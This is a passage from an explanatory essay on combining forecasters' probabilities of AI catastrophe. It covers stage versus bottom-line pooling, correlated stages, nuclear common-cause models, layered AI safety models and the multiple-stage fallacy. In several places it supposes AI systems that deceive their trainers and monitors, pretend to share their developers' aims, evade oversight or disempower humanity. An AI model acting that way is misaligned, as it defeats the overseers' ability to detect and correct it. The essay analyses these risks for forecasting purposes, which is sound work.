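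Kornhauser and Sager reject the general claim that reasons should take priority over conclusions. In their counterexample, three friends are choosing a restaurant. The first prefers a bistro for its food. The second thinks a rib restaurant has better food but prefers the bistro because it is nearby. The third prefers the rib restaurant for its food. Voting on reasons sends them all to the rib restaurant, because two of the three think quality should decide and two think the ribs are better. Yet it would be strange to deny the second friend a vote for the bistro because she cares about convenience. The example involves preferences, on which each person has the final say. Risk estimates are judgments that can be right or wrong by an outside standard, so ignoring the reasons for them is harder to defend.

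But a group can pool its members' conclusions and still consider their reasons. Developers can publish, debate and revise their stage estimates before the group averages the revised totals. The developer with new test results could still change the outcome. The group would not, though, have a single figure for safeguards that depends only on what members think about safeguards.

### The case for pooling conclusions

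Elkin and Pettigrew set out a classic theorem about linear pooling, by Aczél and Wagner and by McConway. Suppose there are at least three possible outcomes, and the group's probability for every event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event and equals their shared figure whenever they all agree. Then the group must use linear pooling. Bottom-line pooling is linear pooling with equal weights, applied to the probability of catastrophe as a whole.

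Dietrich and List note that making each event's probability depend only on opinions about that event has the practical advantage of preventing anyone from changing the result by adding or removing other events. With stage pooling, a committee chair could change the result by redrawing the list of stages. But Dietrich and List find the theorem's first condition implausible for combinations of events. A catastrophe that requires three stages is such a combination, so someone who accepts their objection will not be persuaded by the theorem.

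A more direct argument against stage pooling is that it can lead a group to a decision every member opposes. Suppose a precaution would remove the whole risk but do 15% as much harm as a catastrophe. The two developers who each put the risk at 9% would both reject it. If they pooled by stage they would get 25%, and the group would adopt the precaution. Elkin and Pettigrew show that linear pooling never has this problem when the members value outcomes in the same way, and that every other rule producing a single set of probabilities sometimes does. For a precaution of this kind, stage pooling errs only towards caution, because its result never falls below the lowest member's overall estimate.

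This objection is serious only if the agreement deserves respect. Mongin's argument suggests it may not, because the two developers reject the precaution for incompatible reasons.

Elkin and Pettigrew make a similar argument about expected accuracy. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Unless a group's probabilities are a weighted average of its members' probabilities, with the same weights for every event, there is another set of probabilities that every member expects to score better.

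For North and South, stage pooling gives 60% for capability, 18% for capability with misalignment and 3.6% for catastrophe. Both developers would expect 57.5%, 20% and 5.5% to have a lower total squared error across those three events. The improvement is small, but it is awkward for a group to announce one set of numbers when all its members would prefer another.

### Choosing the premises

Premise-based pooling requires a group to decide which events are basic. Dietrich and List acknowledge that no purely formal test can settle this, because the same collection of events can be built up from many different starting sets. They suggest treating an event as basic if a suitable language can express it in a simple sentence, meaning one that doesn't join smaller sentences with words such as "and" or "or". This test depends on the language. "AI takes over" is a simple sentence, so the catastrophe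 itself might be basic by this test.

How the group divides up the catastrophe can determine whether pooling premises gives a different result from pooling conclusions. Suppose the group divides it into routes that cannot both occur, such as misuse of AI and loss of control over it. Averaging the estimates for each route and then adding the averages gives the same result as averaging everyone's totals, since addition can be done in any order. The two methods can give different results when the group divides the catastrophe into successive stages and multiplies their probabilities.

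One of Dietrich and List's reasons for their axiom also assumes that people reason from the premises to the conclusion. A forecaster may instead start with an overall judgment and adjust the stage estimates to fit it. Or they may settle on a total that differs from what the separate claims imply, as Anthropic did in August. In either case, the stages are not obviously the premises.

### Shared judgments of independence

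Averaging can make two events dependent even when every forecaster thinks they are independent, as Pennock and Wellman's example showed. Wagner (2011) observes in *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation* that people have often recommended that a group preserve every independence on which its experts agree. Bottom-line pooling fails to do this because it amounts to averaging the members' whole probability distributions.

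Elkin and Pettigrew give the example of Bill and Sue, who agree that a coin toss has nothing to do with the weather. Bill gives heads 25% and rain 70%, while Sue gives heads 60% and rain 40%. Their averages are 42.5% for heads and 55% for rain, which multiply to about 23.4%, but the average of their probabilities for heads and rain together is 20.75%. If the group adopts the 20.75% figure along with those averages, learning that the coin landed heads lowers its probability of rain from 55% to about 49%. This happens because heads favours Sue's forecast over Bill's, and Sue thinks rain less likely. The inference makes sense if being right about the coin is a sign of being right about the weather, and is absurd otherwise.

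Elkin and Pettigrew argue that failing to preserve independence can cost a group money. A bookmaker buys four bets from Bill and Sue, one on each combination of coin and weather, and each bet pays $1,000 if it wins. He buys two of the bets at prices based on the average of their probabilities for the combination, and the other two at prices based on multiplying their average probability for the coin by their average for the weather. He pays $947.50 in total. Exactly one bet must win, so Bill and Sue have to pay him $1,000 and lose $52.50 whatever happens.

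This loss is a weaker objection to linear pooling than it appears. Bill and Sue lose because they use two inconsistent sets of prices. They pooled their distributions but still treated the coin and the weather as independent. If they used the pooled distribution for all four bets, their prices would add up to $1,000 and the bookmaker would have no sure profit. The real drawback of linear pooling is that they would have to accept a connection between the coin and the weather that neither of them believes in.

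Genest and Wagner (1987) argued that groups should not insist on preserving independence. Their main reason, as Pennock and Wellman report it, is a theorem about problems with at least five possible outcomes. If a pooling rule makes the relative probability of any two outcomes depend only on the members' probabilities for those two outcomes, it cannot preserve every shared independence without making one member a dictator. Most familiar rules, including linear pooling and rescaled geometric pooling, have this form, so a group that insists on preserving every shared independence must either give up such rules or accept a dictator.

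One could object that the requirement covers too much, since it applies even to independence between elaborate combinations of events that nobody cares about. Pennock and Wellman therefore tried preserving only independence between the main events in a model. This allows a rule that ignores the members and gives every outcome the same probability, but the impossibility returns once the rule must also respect complete agreement among the members.

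They had more success with experts who all accept the same Markov network, which rescaled geometric pooling preserves. In a Markov network, lines join events that influence each other directly, and once the outcomes of an event's neighbours are known, the other events give no further information about it. For the forecaster who gave two independent events 50% each and the one who gave them 80% and 60%, this method produces pooled probabilities of 66.7% and 55.1%. The pooled probability of both events is 36.7%, exactly the product of the unrounded figures.

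This covers some ways of thinking about AI catastrophe but not others. If all the developers believe that capability affects safeguards only through misalignment, rescaled geometric pooling over the complete combinations of outcomes would preserve that belief. But they might instead believe that misalignment and weak safeguards arise independently and that each makes catastrophe more likely. Pennock and Wellman find that geometric pooling generally makes independent causes dependent when they share an effect in this way. Pooling may therefore fail to preserve a causal structure that all the developers agree on.

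### What axioms cannot settle

Axioms restrict how a group's probabilities relate to those of its members, but they cannot ensure that any of those probabilities are accurate. Linear pooling, which averages the members' probabilities, does guarantee that the group's squared error will be smaller than the members' average squared error, whatever happens, unless they all gave the same number. Elkin and Pettigrew show that no other way of combining estimates guarantees this.

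For North and South, the guarantee covers the bottom-line figure of 6.2% but not the stage-pooled 3.6%. If there is no catastrophe, 3.6% has the smaller error. If there is one, its squared error is 0.929, compared with 0.880 for 6.2% and an average of 0.883 for the two developers, so the group would have done better on average by picking a developer at random than by using 3.6%. But the guarantee is only relative to the group's own members, so it doesn't protect against a bias they share.

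In *Consensus by Aggregation and Deliberation*, Bradley (2007) explains why averaging can lose information. Two scientists' reports that a hypothesis is very probable should count for more if they ran separate experiments than if they ran one together. Averaging can miss this difference because the scientists may report the same probabilities in both cases, and weights based on their expertise may not reflect how much evidence they share.

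His clearest example has two events, A and B. One person has observed that A is true and gives B a 30% chance. Another has observed that B is true and gives A a 30% chance. Both therefore put the chance of A and B together at 30%. Each knows that the other was in a position to observe the missing fact, so when they compare probabilities, both should become certain that A and B are true. But any weighted average of their overall estimates is still 30%. Stage pooling comes a little closer, since it averages their probabilities to 65% for each event and multiplies these to get 42%.

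In the story so far, stage pooling comes closer to the right answer, but a small change reverses this. Suppose each person has carefully studied only the event to which they gave 30% and has assumed that the other is certain. Combining their knowledge then gives 30% for each stage and 9% for both. Bottom-line pooling still gives 30% and stage pooling still gives 42%, so stage pooling is now further from the right answer. The two people's probabilities are the same in both versions, so no rule that uses only those probabilities can be right both times.

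## How correlation between stages changes the result

Both pooling methods depend on the estimates developers supply. Each stage estimate assumes that the earlier stages have happened, and those stages are often evidence about the later ones. If a company has built a misaligned system and its tests have missed the problem, alignment has probably turned out to be difficult, and monitoring is more likely to fail than it seemed at the outset. A developer who overlooks this will underestimate the overall probability of catastrophe before any pooling begins.

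Correlation between stages is a feature of the world, or of one person's view of it, so even someone forecasting alone has to allow for it. The two pooling methods give different numbers because of a separate effect, covariance across forecasters, which exists only in a group whose members disagree.

### A model with one hidden factor

Suppose a developer thinks a catastrophe requires three stages: training produces a misaligned system, tests miss the misalignment, and monitoring fails to stop the system. The developer also thinks alignment is either hard or easy, with a 50% chance of each. If it is hard, each stage has an 80% chance of happening. If it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Nothing else connects the stages, so they are independent once the difficulty of alignment is known.

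The chance of catastrophe is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% if alignment is hard and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% if it is easy. The overall chance is the average of these, 25.7%.

Now suppose someone asks the developer about each stage separately, without mentioning the others. The developer answers 45% each time, halfway between 80% and 10%. Multiplying the three estimates gives 9.1%, just over a third of the true figure. Each 45% is correct for its stage alone, but it doesn't take into account what happened at the earlier stages.

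To find the right stage estimates, the developer can count futures. Out of 1,000, alignment is hard in 500 and easy in 500.

| | Alignment hard | Alignment easy | Total | Share of the previous total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All futures | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | |
| Training produces a misaligned system | 400 | 50 | 450 | 45% |
| Tests also miss it | 320 | 5 | 325 | 72.2% |
| Monitoring also fails | 256 | 0.5 | 256.5 | 78.9% |

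Alignment is hard in 320 of the 325 futures where tests have missed a misaligned system, so the estimate for monitoring is close to 80%. Multiplying 45%, 72.2% and 78.9% gives the right answer, 25.7%. The error from ignoring the correlation grows with the number of stages. With six stages of this kind, the true figure is 13.1%, while multiplying six estimates of 45% gives 0.8%.

Ignoring correlation can also make the total too high. Suppose misalignment tends to become visible early, and alarmed developers respond by tightening their safeguards. There is a 50% chance of misalignment, and safeguards would fail 20% of the time with a misaligned system but 40% of the time with an aligned one. Safeguards then have a 30% chance of failing overall, and multiplying that by 50% gives 15%. The true chance of both misalignment and failed safeguards is 50% times 20%, or 10%.

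Disagreement within a group can produce the same figures as the hidden-factor model. If one member is sure that alignment is hard and another is sure that it is easy, bottom-line pooling gives 25.7% and stage pooling gives 9.1%. Asking better questions would not close this gap, because the members' estimates of 80% and 10% are already conditional on the earlier stages.

### Failures that go together in nuclear plants

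Nuclear plants rely on backup pumps, valves and generators, so their engineers have long had to ask how likely several are to fail at once. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, groups components that have a high potential to fail from the same cause, usually because they share a purpose, a manufacturer, a maintenance routine or an environment. An earthquake can strike them all at once, and in an NRC report on earthquakes, the fundamental question is how likely two or more components are to fail.

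The simplest way to estimate such common-cause failures is the beta-factor model, which splits each component's probability of failure into two parts. A share called beta comes from a common cause that disables every component in the group, and the rest comes from causes that affect one component at a time. Suppose each of two pumps has a 1% chance of failing when the plant needs it, and beta is 10%. The common cause has a 0.1% chance of disabling both pumps. Each pump also has a 0.9% chance of failing by itself, so there is about a 0.008% chance that both fail by coincidence. The total chance of losing both pumps is about 0.11%, compared with 0.01% if their failures were independent. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page from a software manual, leaves out the coincidental failures because they add so little.

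A third pump of the same type would lower the estimate that assumes independence to one in a million, but the common cause would still disable all three 0.1% of the time. Several AI safeguards with the same weakness would likewise give little more protection than one. Engineers can estimate beta from records of past failures, but AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes, so they would also have to rely on judgment for beta.

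Engineers also account for correlation between estimates that rely on the same data. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of pumps whose failure rates an analyst has estimated from a single set of data. If the estimate is too low for one pump, it is too low for all of them. Suppose the unknown probability q that a pump of this type fails is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, so its mean is 1%. Even if the pumps don't affect each other, the chance that two pumps both fail is the mean of q², which is 0.0181%. Squaring the mean gives only 0.01%.

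The difference is the variance of q, its average squared distance from its mean m:

variance = mean((q − m)²) = mean(q²) − 2m × mean(q) + m² = mean(q²) − m².

In the hidden-factor model, q is either 80% or 10%, with a mean of 45%. The square of the mean is 20.25%, and the variance is 0.35 × 0.35 = 12.25%. Their sum, 32.5%, matches the 325 futures in which training produces a misaligned system and tests miss it.

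In a computer simulation of a plant, analysts can account for this shared uncertainty by drawing one value of q in each trial and using it for every pump of that type. Drouin and colleagues also warn that analysts, who often discard combinations of failures that look too rare to matter, may discard the wrong ones if they ignore the shared uncertainty.

Allowing for common causes does not account for shared uncertainty, so Drouin and colleagues want plant models to include both. Thousands of tests would remove the uncertainty about q, and engineers could then safely multiply, but a flood could still disable both pumps. The difficulty of alignment in the example is like q, a fixed fact that nobody has discovered yet. A deceptive system that fools tests and monitoring with the same trick would be more like the flood.

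### Asking experts how events are connected

Without failure records, analysts have to ask experts how strongly events are connected. Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017), in *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*, review the ways of doing this and find that no method is best in every respect.

One option is to ask forecasters how likely B is if A has happened, which is the probability that stage pooling requires. People find this hard. In one experiment, MBA students judged relationships such as the one between height and weight. Asking for conditional probabilities ranked fourth out of six methods for accuracy and among the worst for coherence. Asking for the probability that both events happen was the least accurate method. People also confuse the probability of B given A with that of A given B. For example, a developer asked how likely safeguards are to fail if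 a system is misaligned might instead judge how likely a system is to be misaligned if safeguards have failed. The questions also get harder at later stages, because the sixth asks the forecaster to suppose that five other things have happened.

Experts can instead state a correlation directly, as a number from −1 to 1. Several experiments found this more accurate than asking for probabilities, but other researchers consider it unreliable even when trained statisticians do it. Words are easier. Swain and Guttmann's Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, from 1983, turns a verbal rating of the dependence between two errors into a conditional probability:

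P(B given A) = (1 + K × P(B)) / (K + 1).

K depends on the word the expert chooses. Here is the result of applying this formula to the second and third stages of the hidden-factor model, starting from 45% for each.

| Dependence | K | Second and third stages | Whole catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | Infinite | 45% | 9.1% |
| Low | 19 | 47.8% | 10.3% |
| Medium | 6 | 52.9% | 12.6% |
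| High | 1 | 72.5% | 23.7% |
| Complete | 0 | 100% | 45% |

Choosing "high" gives a result close to the true 25.7%, but a developer who chose "medium" would get about half that. The formula was designed for human errors, and there is no particular reason to expect its five words to suit AI catastrophe.

Werner and colleagues also describe adding background variables that explain why the events are correlated and that experts find easier to judge. In the example, the developer would estimate the chance that alignment is hard, then the chance of each stage if it is hard and if it is easy. This takes seven estimates instead of three, but the developer doesn't have to work out what one stage implies about another. The chosen variable may miss other connections, such as commercial pressure that leads a company to rush both its tests and its monitoring.

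Much of the evidence on these methods comes from students judging simple things like height and weight. Practice helps, and weather forecasters get frequent feedback on the correlations they estimate, but nobody gets such feedback on AI catastrophe. In a rainfall study cited by Werner and colleagues, the experts who were best at judging single quantities were not the best at judging the relationships between them. A committee that gives more weight to developers with good records on separate questions may therefore trust the wrong people about how those questions are related.

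### Layered safety models of AI risk

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne apply the chain rule to what engineers call a Swiss cheese model, in which each layer of safety is a slice with holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Their model has four layers. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful (technical plateau), or humanity could ban the research (cultural plateau). If extremely powerful AI arrives anyway, its goals could keep it from destroying humanity (alignment), or people could reliably detect and disable any system that would do so (oversight).

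Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail. Destruction here includes near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy, over a few thousand years. If each layer has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. It rises to 65.6% if that chance is 10% for each layer, and falls to 0.01% if it is 90%.

The chain rule allows for correlated layers, but only if people estimate each layer's chance of failing given that the earlier layers have failed. Cappelen and colleagues describe the challenges to the four layers as "structurally independent", but acknowledge that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. For example, an AI in strategic conflict with humanity would be harder both to align and to control.

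This overlap affects one of their own calculations. If there is a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI arrives, keeping the risk of destruction at or below 5% requires at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight works. If each has a 50% chance of working and they fail independently, both fail 25% of the time, which just meets that requirement. But if alignment failing raises the chance that oversight fails from 50% to 70%, both fail 35% of the time and the risk of destruction is 7%.

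*What are the odds?* (Grossi 2025), a commentary on the paper, argues that 50% is too high a chance to give oversight, even for someone with no information. People would probably need AI to oversee extremely powerful AI, and this works only if the overseeing AI is aligned. Grossi splits oversight's 50% equally between methods that need aligned AI and methods that do not. Once alignment has failed, oversight has only a 25% chance of working, and the chance of destruction rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. (He calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%.) He then adds a third type of oversight, banning the research, which is no help once a ban has failed. Oversight then keeps only a third of its original 50%, and the chance of destruction reaches 10.4%.

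These figures rely on the principle of indifference, which gives options equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour one. Grossi admits that the principle is controversial. If he listed more types of oversight that depend on earlier layers, the result would rise towards 12.5% without any new evidence.

Grossi's numbers are slightly inconsistent. He assumes that aligned AI would make oversight certain. If alignment and oversight each have a 50% chance overall, oversight would then always fail when alignment fails. With consistent numbers, the chance of destruction would be 12.5%, which strengthens his conclusion. But Cappelen and colleagues' 50% for oversight is already conditional on alignment having failed. Someone who took that condition into account when choosing 50% would have no reason to lower it. Grossi's argument is best understood as a warning to people who choose 50% without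 thinking about the earlier layers.

Guarro (2014) identifies a more general problem in *Open Conceptual Questions in the Application of Uncertainty Analysis*. An analyst cannot start out equally ignorant about the parts of a system and the whole. Suppose a system fails if either of two components fails. Treating every failure probability from 0% to 100% as equally likely for each component gives an average of 50% for each component but 75% for the system. Treating every probability as equally likely for the system instead gives an average of 50%. If ten tests then produce one failure, in one of the components, the estimate for the system becomes about 24% for an analyst who started from the components and 17% for one who started from the system. Similarly, indifference about each of the four layers gives a 6.25% chance of destruction, while indifference about destruction itself gives 50%.

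Guarro observes that whether it is better to start from components or from the whole system depends on which is better known. Most data on nuclear plants concern components. With rockets, it is easier to say that a launch vehicle fails on 1% to 10% of missions than how often one of its valves fails. There is no record at either level for AI catastrophe.

Layers can also affect each other in ways that a row of slices does not show. In Grossi's example of a failed ban, research funding dries up, a powerful AI emerges anyway, and people face it with outdated methods of control. Cappelen and colleagues describe how success in one layer could weaken another, because safety technology that prevents a small disaster may also prevent the ban that the disaster would have provoked. A stage estimate can account for such effects, but the forecaster has to imagine how the earlier layers failed, not just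 assume that they did.

Replying to other critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound, because humanity might survive in a way they have not listed. Grossi calculates that one extra layer with a 50% chance of working would halve the 6.25%, and that four such layers would reduce it to 0.39%. The calculation again assumes that the extra layers keep their 50% chance after the others have failed. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much, especially if oversight includes using trusted AI systems to check more capable ones. But using AI systems this way makes oversight depend more heavily on alignment, which was Grossi's worry.

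### Whether AI safety measures fail together

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examine how far AI alignment techniques share weaknesses. They begin with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if the failures are independent, and 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated.

They then compare seven actual techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capability or a model that pretends to share its developers' aims. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into current training: training a model on feedback from people, on feedback from another AI, or under a supervisor less capable than the model. The same five conditions could defeat all three, so a company that used them together would have much less protection than three independent techniques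 would provide.

Other combinations look better. In AI debate, two systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. In Dung and Mai's comparison, the only weakness these two techniques share is that a model may apply what it learned in alignment training dangerously in new situations. Of the seven techniques, only a proposed AI that answers questions without pursuing goals avoids that weakness.

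Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It covers whether a condition could defeat a technique but not how often it would, so nobody can calculate a beta from it. They also leave out monitoring and other controls on systems that are already misaligned. Their results are therefore a reason to raise the estimate for misalignment, but weaker evidence about how likely safeguards are to fail once it occurs. The clearest link between misalignment and safeguard failure is the model that pretends to share its developers' aims, since a system that can deceive its trainers may also be able to deceive whoever monitors it.

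### What each pooling method needs from forecasters

Stage pooling works only if every member of the group answers the conditional questions as conditional. Suppose all the members accept the hidden-factor model. If they all give 45%, 72.2% and 78.9%, stage pooling gives the correct 25.7%. If half of them instead give 45% for every stage, the averages become 45%, 58.6% and 62.0%, and the result falls to 16.3%. The group would appear to disagree about tests and monitoring, but only because half its members had misread the questions. Even those who read them correctly may adjust too little from one stage to the next, as critics of multi-stage forecasts claim.

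A committee could check for this by asking for the probability of each later stage twice, first on its own and then on the condition that the earlier stages have happened. If a developer answers 45% both times, the committee can ask whether they believe the stages are independent or ignored the condition.

Pooling overall estimates doesn't require developers to give conditional probabilities. Each developer can allow for correlation by using the chain rule, thinking about a hidden factor or relying on intuition. But a developer who privately multiplies three stage probabilities of 45% will submit 9.1%, and the group cannot distinguish this from the 9.1% of someone who has allowed for correlation and is more optimistic about alignment.

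## The multiple-stage fallacy and its critics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, thinks people should give up multiplying stage estimates because the result is so often far too low. In a March 2016 Facebook post, he called this error the multiple-stage fallacy. A person making it lists the stages that must happen before an event, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a small number. Yudkowsky objects that this method can make almost any event look unlikely.

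He blames three habits. People update too little on the earlier stages, overlook other routes to the outcome, and avoid probabilities close to 1.

### Nate Silver's estimate for Donald Trump

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six "stages of doom" and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each. Multiplying these six probabilities gives 1.6%, which rounds to Silver's 2%. Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* describes two of the stages, "heightened scrutiny", when voters start to look at a candidate's strengths and weaknesses, and an "endgame", when party leaders might try to block him.

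When Yudkowsky wrote his post, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put it at 74%. Trump later won the nomination.

Events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen, so Trump's win doesn't prove Silver wrong. But Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, point out a problem that existed before anyone voted. All 17 original candidates had to attract attention, withstand scrutiny, do well in early states and collect delegates. If each had faced the same six stages with a 50% chance at each, their chances of winning the nomination would have added up to about 27%, leaving a 73% chance that none of them won it. One of them almost certainly would, so their chances should have averaged nearly 6%, and Trump was ahead in the polls. Some candidates could still have been well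 below the average, but 50% a stage is not a safe default for a forecaster who knows very little.

The number of stages was arbitrary too, as Scientific American notes. The same coin tosses give 6.3% with four stages and 0.8% with seven.

According to Business Insider's *Nate Silver: Why I 'screwed up' on Donald Trump*, Silver mainly blamed the lack of a statistical model behind his early forecasts, which he called educated guesses and admitted were overconfident. He also thought he had "over-learned" a lesson from the previous election, when he criticised experts for dismissing Herman Cain, who dropped out a month later. If so, his low estimate for Trump may owe as much to his general view of such candidates as to multiplying stage probabilities.

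Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, mentions Silver's later claim that he should have started from a probability of 10% to 12%. Raising each of the six stages from 50% to 70% would have given 11.8%. So a forecaster can be off by a factor of seven without making a glaring mistake at any one stage.

### Updating on the earlier stages

To estimate the last two stages, Silver needed to imagine a Trump who had already got through the first four. Yudkowsky suspects that he instead pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates the following spring. Even people who know to assume the earlier successes may adjust their estimates too little, because imagining a surprise affects them less than seeing one.

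The gap between 25% and 74% probably exaggerates Silver's error, though. His August estimate had to cover every way Trump might pass the first four stages, including narrowly. Market prices in March reflected only the way he had actually passed them, and traders had months of polls and results to go on. Suppose that, if Trump passed those stages, he was equally likely to be left with a 74% chance or a 30% chance. The right estimate in August would then have been 52%, about twice Silver's figure but well below the markets'.

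The chain rule is true by definition, so none of this counts against it. Some defenders of the method therefore dislike the word "fallacy". Any mistake is in the estimates, and a critic ought to say which estimate is wrong.

Jeff Kaufman made this point in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), after Yudkowsky called one of his blog posts an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. In the post, Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that a company would freeze his body after death and future technology would revive him. He replied that all his estimates assumed the earlier steps had gone well. His probability that the cryonics company would go out of business, for example, assumed that society had not collapsed first. He had also considered what success at the earlier steps would imply. He thought it unlikely that simulating him on a computer would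 be too expensive, because a society able to do it at all would probably have very cheap computers.

Kaufman conceded that it is hard to take in several imagined surprises at once, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's post gave a good example. Kaufman's numbers implied roughly a 3% chance that freezing and storage would go well. If both did go well, one simple explanation would be that cryonics had become a large, successful industry, which would make nearly all the later obstacles smaller. Revising each of Kaufman's estimates, about 30 in all, for every explanation of this kind would be daunting.

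The hidden-factor model is one reason for stage estimates to rise as stages pass. Another is that people usually estimate the chance of AI catastrophe because someone else has predicted it, and if the early stages happen, that person has been right several times in a row and deserves more trust about what comes next.

Suppose a forecaster's own reasoning gives each of six stages a 50% chance, regardless of what happened in earlier stages. She also allows a 10% chance that a rival, who gives every stage 90%, understands the problem better. Each time a stage happens, she should give the rival's estimates more weight.

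| Stages already passed | Weight on the rival's view | Estimate for the next stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 54% |
| 1 | 17% | 57% |
| 2 | 26% | 61% |
| 3 | 39% | 66% |
| 4 | 54% | 72% |
| 5 | 68% | 77% |

Multiplying the last column gives 6.7%, more than four times the 1.6% that her own reasoning implies. If she had included the rival's view at the start but never shifted the weights, she would have used 54% six times and got 2.5%. This is the same calculation as in the horse race, but done by one person. It is hard to do intuitively because she has to trust the rival's figure for the fifth stage without knowing why the rival was right about the first four.

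Carlsmith considered this kind of link between stages in his replies to Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky and had sent him detailed criticism of his 2021 report on power-seeking AI. They published the exchange as *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Carlsmith doubted that the difficulty of alignment is, in reality, closely linked to how soon advanced AI arrives or how well society responds. The best connection he could find was that all three bear on whether Yudkowsky is right about things in general. He suggested an alternative argument with only two steps, which are the chance that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070 and the chance that Yudkowsky and his colleagues are right about what happens if it does. This makes deference to them a premise that people can debate, rather than an adjustment they are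 likely to forget.

### Other routes to the same outcome

The full probability of an outcome also includes the futures in which it comes about in some other way:

P(outcome) = P(all stages) + P(outcome without all the stages).

The second term can easily be larger than the first. Six stages at 50% multiply to 1.6%. If the outcome would still happen in a tenth of the futures where at least one stage fails, its total probability is 11.4%. With three stages at 50%, the same assumption raises the total from 12.5% to 21.3%. The second term matters more for long lists because nearly all the probability is in futures where at least one stage fails.

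Yudkowsky did not think it was a major problem that Silver's forecast assumed losing any one stage would end Trump's chances. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam were less sure, since they saw little justification for that assumption. Kaufman replied that cryonics has only one likely route to success, which is scanning the brain and simulating it. He gave the main alternative, reviving the frozen body itself, less than a 0.1% chance because the chemicals that protect the body during freezing are too toxic.

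Carlsmith put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, counting only scenarios in which all his premises are true. Soares thought catastrophe could also happen if some of them were false. For example, one premise requires that misaligned systems be at least superficially attractive to deploy, but people might deploy them unintentionally. Carlsmith added that developers might build such systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or that alignment might be easy and people might still get it wrong. He did not think these scenarios made up close to half of the risk from power-seeking AI, so the total would stay below 10%. He reasoned that almost any story of AI takeover includes his later premises, such as AI systems doing enormous damage and then disempowering humanity.

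*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite danger, which comes from looking for more routes. An argument is disjunctive if any one of several things would be enough for its conclusion. Suppose there are ten mutually exclusive routes to a catastrophe, each with a 2% chance, for a total of 20%. A forecaster who gives each route 5% will get 50%, though none of the ten estimates looks extreme. People seldom add up such a list. More often they say the case is disjunctive and leave the high probability implied.

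The two errors are often the same error described in two ways. Kaufman's first attempt at the cryonics estimate included so many categories of "other" problems that these alone gave a 75% chance of failure. One could say that he overestimated the probabilities of many routes to failure or that he underestimated the probabilities of many stages required for success. He fixed this in a later version.

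### Probabilities close to 1

When people are unsure, they tend to choose probabilities in the middle of the range. Yudkowsky argues that this allows someone to push the estimated probability of anything towards zero by adding stages, even if the audience supplies the numbers, and that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to do so. Kaufman said he was not such a sceptic, because he wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up.

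A high total over many stages requires stage estimates that sound overconfident. For example, the markets' 74% for Trump's last two stages meant roughly 90% for collecting enough delegates and 80% for then winning at the convention. Yudkowsky thinks that people who have read a lot about overconfidence are especially reluctant to give numbers like these. The table shows how high each stage estimate must be to reach a given total if all the estimates are equal.

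| Total | 3 stages | 6 stages | 10 stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 79% |
| 50% | 79% | 89% | 93% |
| 90% | 97% | 98% | 99% |

Someone who never goes above 80% for any stage therefore cannot give a ten-stage event more than an 11% chance.

Soares applied this criticism to Carlsmith's report. If a forecaster tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n stages, the estimates will be around 50% and their product around 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith had set out his argument in both six-stage and three-stage forms, and his 5% estimate is close to the geometric mean of those two figures. Soares worried that the estimate mostly reflected the form of the argument.

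He then tested himself by estimating the premises in two versions of the argument. He gave 85%, 95% and 95% for Carlsmith's three-premise version, which multiply to 77%, and 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100% for the six-premise version, which multiply to about 69%. He had predicted that the longer version would give a lower figure, and he said his actual probability of catastrophe was higher than either. He expected his later estimates to rise if he thought about them longer, and he also gave some probability to catastrophes outside the premises.

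The drop from 77% to 69% is weak evidence of the fallacy, because Soares chose the six numbers quickly and to the nearest 5%. Changing the 90% to 95% and one of the 95% figures to 100% would bring the product back to 77%. Still, the drop shows that a little hedging can move the result, even when the estimator is watching for the problem.

Carlsmith's main reply was that some arguments really do need many things to be true. His example was a prediction that you will win the lottery and, shortly afterward, be struck by lightning on New Year's Day while a shark is eating you. Multiplying the probabilities of the parts is the right way to see how unlikely this is. A rule against long lists of stages would forbid good reasoning along with bad, so the forecaster has to judge how many separate claims an argument contains. Carlsmith thought his own argument contained at least two and probably three: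 advanced AI arrives by 2070, alignment is a difficult problem, and humanity fails to solve it and loses control. If a hidden factor connects the stages, he would make it a premise. In Trump's case, the forecaster could estimate directly how likely it was that Trump was a very effective campaigner, while leaving some chance that he would win even if he wasn't.

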